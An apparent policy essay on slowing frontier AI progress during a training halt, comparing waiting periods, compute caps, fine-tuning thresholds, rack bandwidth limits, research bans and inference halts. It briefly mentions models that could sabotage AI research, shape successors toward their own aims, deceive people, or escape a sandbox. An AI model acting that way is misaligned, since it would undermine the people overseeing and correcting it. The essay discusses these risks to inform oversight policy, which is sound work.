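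Some models allow progress to speed up even when compute is fixed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that AI has automated AI research, so better software supplies more research labour, which produces still better software. Whitfill and Wu also hold everything but the algorithms constant and work out when this loop would make growth explosive. If labour cannot easily replace compute, growth explodes only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible because people could then have produced an explosion without AI. If labour can replace compute, explosive growth is much easier to achieve.

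In both calculations, the company can turn new algorithms into better models or into more copies on the same chips. A training halt blocks the better models, so f could exceed 1 only through the smaller feedback loops from better scaffolds and copies that need less compute. That looks unlikely for the models of 2026.

None of these models gives a figure for a halt to training. Their results support a low f for a complete halt, because progress in them continues at only 10% to about 55% of normal even when companies may still train, and a complete halt would postpone much of that progress. I am much more confident that f is low than I am in any particular value, because no published model includes scaffolds and extra inference on frozen models as a separate source of progress.

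### Measuring the inputs during a real pause

For a halt of six months, the size of the unused one-off gain matters most. Raising it from 2 times to 4 times adds 3.1 months, while raising f by 0.1 adds about 18 days. The continuing term exceeds the one-off term after roughly eight months in both the low and the high case, so a government planning a halt of several years should focus mainly on f.

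A company can separate the two by testing its best system repeatedly during a pause. Testing only at the start and the end gives R but cannot show whether the improvement is still going on. Suppose Arden's index normally rises by one point a month, and its scores during a halt are these:

| Months into the halt | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 62.8 |

From the second month on, the score rises by 0.2 points a month, so f is 0.2. Extending that line back to the start gives 61.6, so the one-off gain was 1.6 points, or 1.6 months of progress. After six months, the total gain is 2.8 months of progress. If the later scores had been flat, Arden would have evidence that its existing models had run out of easy gains, at least on those tests.

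Real scores are noisier, so the company would need many tasks and several runs of each. It should also keep a copy of the system from the first day and retest it alongside the new one, to catch changes in the tests. Every test needs a fixed limit on cost per task, or the company can raise its score by spending more and mistake that for a better scaffold. A separate run with a much larger budget would show what a determined attacker could achieve. The company should test for dangerous abilities on the same schedule, since those abilities may improve faster than the general index.

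To measure the normal rate g, Arden would have to test older models with the best scaffolds of their time, so that g includes scaffold work, as R does. To express the result in compute, it would also need models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, which large developers usually have from scaling experiments.

Staffing changes can distort these estimates. Moving engineers to security work, as in the 2026 pauses, would lower f, while moving training engineers to work on scaffolds would raise S. An outside evaluator could tell these effects apart with a record of who worked on what and how many chips went to experiments and research agents. The order to halt would also have to exempt the tests. OpenAI's September pause did not exempt tests of its most capable models.

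## Halts that also cover internal use and research

A training halt leaves a company free to use its best model to do research and to run experiments on the chips that training would have used. Several proposals from 2026 would restrict that work by limiting how a company uses its newest models, how much computing power it uses for research, or which research it may do. Most of their supporters offer them as alternatives to a halt, but a government could combine any of them with a halt.

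### Waiting periods for new models

Anthropic adopted a waiting period on 30 November 2026. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security work, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

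Amodei wants the wait to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He describes a range of such activities, starting with routine jobs that AI companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, each model would build its successor without anyone intervening or understanding what was happening. Amodei thinks models may soon be capable of this and that no company should let them do it. A wait doesn't determine how far along the range a company may go, but it prevents a new model from starting work on its successor the day its training ends.

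Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can stop. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that point by 84 days. He deliberately chose assumptions generous to Anthropic, since six generations may be too many and he assumes no progress during the waits.

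Lifland expects a smaller effect. In his group's model of AI progress, a 14-day wait, kept in place throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement of a model.

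Häggström's figure is higher mainly because researchers keep working with the previous model during a wait. At Arden, the newest model makes researchers 3.5 times as productive and the previous one twice as productive. Greenblatt's exponents imply that research during the wait runs at 74% of its speed with the new model (2^0.55 / 3.5^0.55), so each 14-day wait delays research by about 3.7 days, or 22 days over six generations. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by three to five months in total. The two productivity figures are invented, so the closeness to Lifland's estimates is partly luck.

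Lifland's group also modelled Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training, with research continuing, and found a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. His model also attributes much of AI progress to research, so someone who believes that bigger runs matter more would estimate a longer delay. This is the only published estimate of the time a company gains by delaying just a pre-training run.

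Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, says the proposed legal waits are also too short and nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. According to The Straits Times, Amodei has responded to such worries by saying that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from working on the next generation immediately. Lifland would like a longer period but calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the method.

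A waiting period does even less during a training halt. If Arden's newest model finished training the week before a six-month halt, its researchers would lose about four days of progress to a 14-day wait. They could then use the model for the rest of the halt, and the rule would have no further effect because no new models would arrive.

### Older models and capability ceilings

A longer lag has more effect. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. One reason, separate from speed, is that a model capable of sabotaging AI research, or of shaping the next model to serve its own aims, would get access to that research later.

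Under a training halt, even this rule would gradually lose its effect. Arden's researchers would be using a nine-month-old model when the halt began and would switch to better ones as each reached that age, so their research would speed up during the halt. After nine months, the rule would no longer exclude any of Arden's models.

Under a freeze, the government sets a capability level and forbids companies to use any model above it for AI research, however old the model becomes. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by Lifland and a colleague, distinguishes rules that cover only a company's internal use from uniform rules that also cover outside users. Under an internal-only rule, a company barred from using its own new model could still use a competitor's released one. A uniform rule is harder to enforce because every company that sells access to a model would have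 to recognise when a customer is using it for AI research.

### Who decides what counts as safety work

Anthropic's rule exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Much research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, the company repaired its practice environments in the spring as safety work, but the repairs probably also made later reinforcement learning more effective. Similarly, a more reliable way to grade a model's answers helps people supervise that model and helps the company train the next one.

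Lifland and colleagues propose a rule that avoids judging each project's purpose. A company would have to reserve a minimum share of its computing power, perhaps 25%, for safety work, and publish all the code and results from it, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check only that the company had published them. A company would have little reason to hide capability research in that share, because competitors could read the results.

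Publishing a report on how a model escaped its sandbox may help attackers, so security work would need many of the exceptions. Publishing any safety method that improves training would also help competitors, and could add to the stored gains that companies across the industry use when a halt ends. No company has tried the scheme, and Anthropic's exemption has no comparable check.

### Limits on research compute

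Larsen and Dean would cap the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research and development. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not think a year is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable system.

In their illustrative budget, capability work takes 64% of a company's chips, so the cap would cut that work to less than a quarter of its size. Using Greenblatt's exponents, with labour unchanged, the pace of research would fall by 48%. If labour cannot replace compute at all, the pace would fall by 77%. The 48% figure is probably too low, because the AI agents that supply some of the labour would run on the same capped chips. Tadepalli, who attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to research compute, favours limits of this kind. During a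 training halt, such limits would also stop a company from moving the freed chips to experiments.

In the fuller version of Larsen and Dean's proposal, each company would show that it was within the cap by logging every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data. It would weight the hours by chip type, separate capability research from other work, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Larsen and Dean concede that determined companies could get around the basic method. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

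Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every restriction on research, including a waiting period, needs these records. A company breaking the rules would do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was watching. An evaluator who sat with Arden's engineers for 14 days and saw nobody use the new model for capability research would still need to know how Arden was using its other chips.

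Lifland rates caps and lags about equally, with caps perhaps slightly better. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, while a lag has more of its effect over the long term, so the best policy would combine the two. He wrote the comparison partly in reply to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who prefers blocking the internal use of new models to moving compute away from research. Lifland thinks the choice is close enough that people should back whichever measure is politically easier.

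If caps stop a company from using its chips for research, it will sell more inference, which adds to the other sources of residual progress. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers would get about 2.7 times as much computing power. They could have their models think longer or make more attempts at each task, and some would use the extra capacity to do AI research themselves.

Lifland and colleagues also describe a stricter version, a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. This would stop training, experiments and research agents inside the companies, and auditors could check it relatively easily because any other use of the chips would break the rule. They see this as a stopgap until measures that allow training to resume are in place. Their next step would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety work, leaving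 at most 5% for everything else.

### Training limits low enough to include fine-tuning

A ban on frontier runs does not stop a company from fine-tuning an existing model. MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement with much lower limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require developers to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 and get approval for them, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). A frontier run in 2025 used 10 to 100 times more computation than the 10^24 limit.

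The shares of training compute that Davidson and colleagues collected show roughly what such limits would cover. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^26 operations, and regulators count each later run separately. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers, at 10% of the original compute, would take 10^25 operations and be illegal. Training a verifier, at 0.05%, would take 5 × 10^22 and need approval. Teaching the model to browse the web, at 0.01%, would take 10^22, right at the threshold for needing approval. Developers could still make smaller improvements freely, and could split a large run into several small ones unless regulators added them up.

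Governments could also limit the connections between chips. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a server rack can answer a customer's question with little data from outside. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, on the Alignment Forum, considers limiting the data entering or leaving each rack to 100 kilobytes a second. The figure is based on Google, which in late 2025 had computing power equal to about 3 million H100 chips and processed 480 trillion tokens of text a month. Spread evenly over racks of 100 chips, that is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second for each rack. The limit would leave room for five times as much text, though images and video need more data.

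The limit would let governments slow training without interrupting service to customers. But 100 chips are a lot for a researcher. About half of the innovations in Barnett's sample would have been possible with eight H100s, and most fine-tuning for tool use would fit in one rack if the company were willing to wait. The limit would therefore be effective against frontier runs but would do little to slow the progress that continues without them.

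Neither the compute limits nor the rack limit affects scaffolds, prompts or longer reasoning. The rack limit might even leave more compute for inference, because chips that cannot train a large model can still run one.

### Bans on research and on self-improving AI

A compute limit alone cannot stop the search for better algorithms. Training the original Transformer took about 1/250 of the computation at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval. The agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would also legally prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

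A ban on research limits the gains that companies can store up during a halt, which most other measures do not. If nobody is allowed to develop a more efficient training method, no company can use one when the halt ends. The ban also keeps a fixed compute limit from weakening, because better algorithms would let companies train more capable models with the same compute.

Enforcement is the main weakness of a ban on research. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but a researcher can work out a new training method on paper and test it on a few chips, which look the same whether the idea is forbidden or permitted. Governments would have to depend on whistleblowers, interviews and the good behaviour of researchers. The ban would also have to define which research is forbidden, which is difficult because the same advance can help ordinary users and speed up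 AI research. For example, a way to run models on half the memory makes AI cheaper for a hospital and lets a company run twice as many research agents.

Some politicians would ban only one kind of research. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on AI that improves itself, with criminal penalties and mandatory liability. Such a ban would be hard to write because of the range of activities Amodei describes. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, including code for training the next Claude, so a ban on any help from models would forbid most of how the company now works. Fully autonomous self-improvement doesn't exist yet, so a ban limited to that wouldn't forbid anything done today.

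Jakub Pachocki has proposed a common capability limit, which would not need to list the activities it covers. Companies would stay below the limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. He has not said what the first limit would be or when it would start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Such a limit could cover capability gains from every source, as long as evaluators test the whole system with its best scaffold and plenty of inference.

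Governments could instead limit risk. Under the most ambitious option from Lifland and colleagues, outside assessors would estimate the danger each company poses, and the law might require a company to keep its risk of causing human extinction or a comparable disaster below 1% a month. A company could then advance when it had a strong case that it was safe. The group admits that such judgements are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, doubt that anyone can yet reliably judge a model's future dangers. They warn that approving models one by one would let companies continue dangerous work with official endorsement.

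### Halts on inference

Shutting down the strongest models removes almost everything they could contribute without further training. Engineers cannot test a new scaffold without running the model, users cannot make extra attempts, and research agents stop. Only research by people and by weaker models continues. OpenAI stopped tool-using inference of its most capable models for 11 days in September. A similar halt that covered more models would leave less residual progress.

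Extending a halt to more uses also quickly increases the harm it does. A halt on all inference would immediately break the products that customers have built on these models. It would also hinder safety work that relies on AI. OpenAI used agents to test its sandboxes in September, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding the security issues that the company fixed during its training delay.

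A government could reduce the downsides of such a halt by stopping only internal inference on the strongest models, or by exempting named safety projects. Each exemption allows some progress to continue, because staff who run a model to study its failures also learn how to get more out of it.

### The dispute over a full stop

Amodei rejects a stop or pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that researchers need capable models to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them would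 greatly reduce the risk.

Those who want a full stop mostly disagree with him about how long the safety work will take. Lifland does not believe that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. He wants an immediate pause on research, partly as a signal to China, after which governments would try to negotiate a slowdown lasting many years. If China refused and raced ahead, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Häggström wants an unconditional stop. He holds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place.

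Much of the case against a wider halt depends on rivals continuing to develop AI, and that risk varies with the type of limit. ChinaTalk estimates that limiting American companies' compute, or their use of AI for research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Chinese developers would have less to copy, and each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. By the earlier estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company that halved its training compute would lose about two and a half months of normal progress, compared with a lead of six to seven months. The loss would be larger if the company also cut research, and it would keep growing for as long as the limits lasted.

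Smaller companies object that a freeze would protect the leaders. New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, puts the institute's model about six months behind the best, and that an industry-wide freeze would keep it there. The objection is weaker against rules that apply only to companies at the frontier, as Amodei proposes, because the others could keep catching up. But the rules would have to cover any company that caught up, or they would stop working.

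Private agreements between companies also carry a legal risk. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which held back improvements to paid subscriptions. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

### Measures and the sources of progress they affect

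The table assumes that a training halt is already in force and shows what each measure would add to it.

| Measure | Scaffolds and prompts | More inference per task | Light fine-tuning | Experiments on algorithms | Research by trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays the newest model by two weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays the newest model by two to three months |
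| Only models nine months old for research | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Excludes newer models until they reach that age |
| Capability freeze on models used for research | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Excludes stronger models for as long as it lasts |
| 15% cap on capability research | Little effect | Customers probably get more | Slows it | Slows them | Slows it |
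| All compute to customers | Stops companies' own tests; customers continue | Customers get more | Stops it | Stops them | Stops it inside companies |
| Training ban above 10^24 operations, approval above 10^22 | No effect | No effect | Stops or controls all but small runs | Affects only large ones | No effect |
| Limit on data between racks | No effect | Little effect on text | Slows runs that need several racks | Slows runs that need several racks | No effect |
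| Ban on algorithmic research | Depends on the definition | No effect | Depends on the definition | Stops them where governments can enforce it | Stops it where governments can enforce it |
| No inference on the strongest models | Stops work on those models | Stops it for those models | New skills go unused | No direct effect | Leaves only weaker models |
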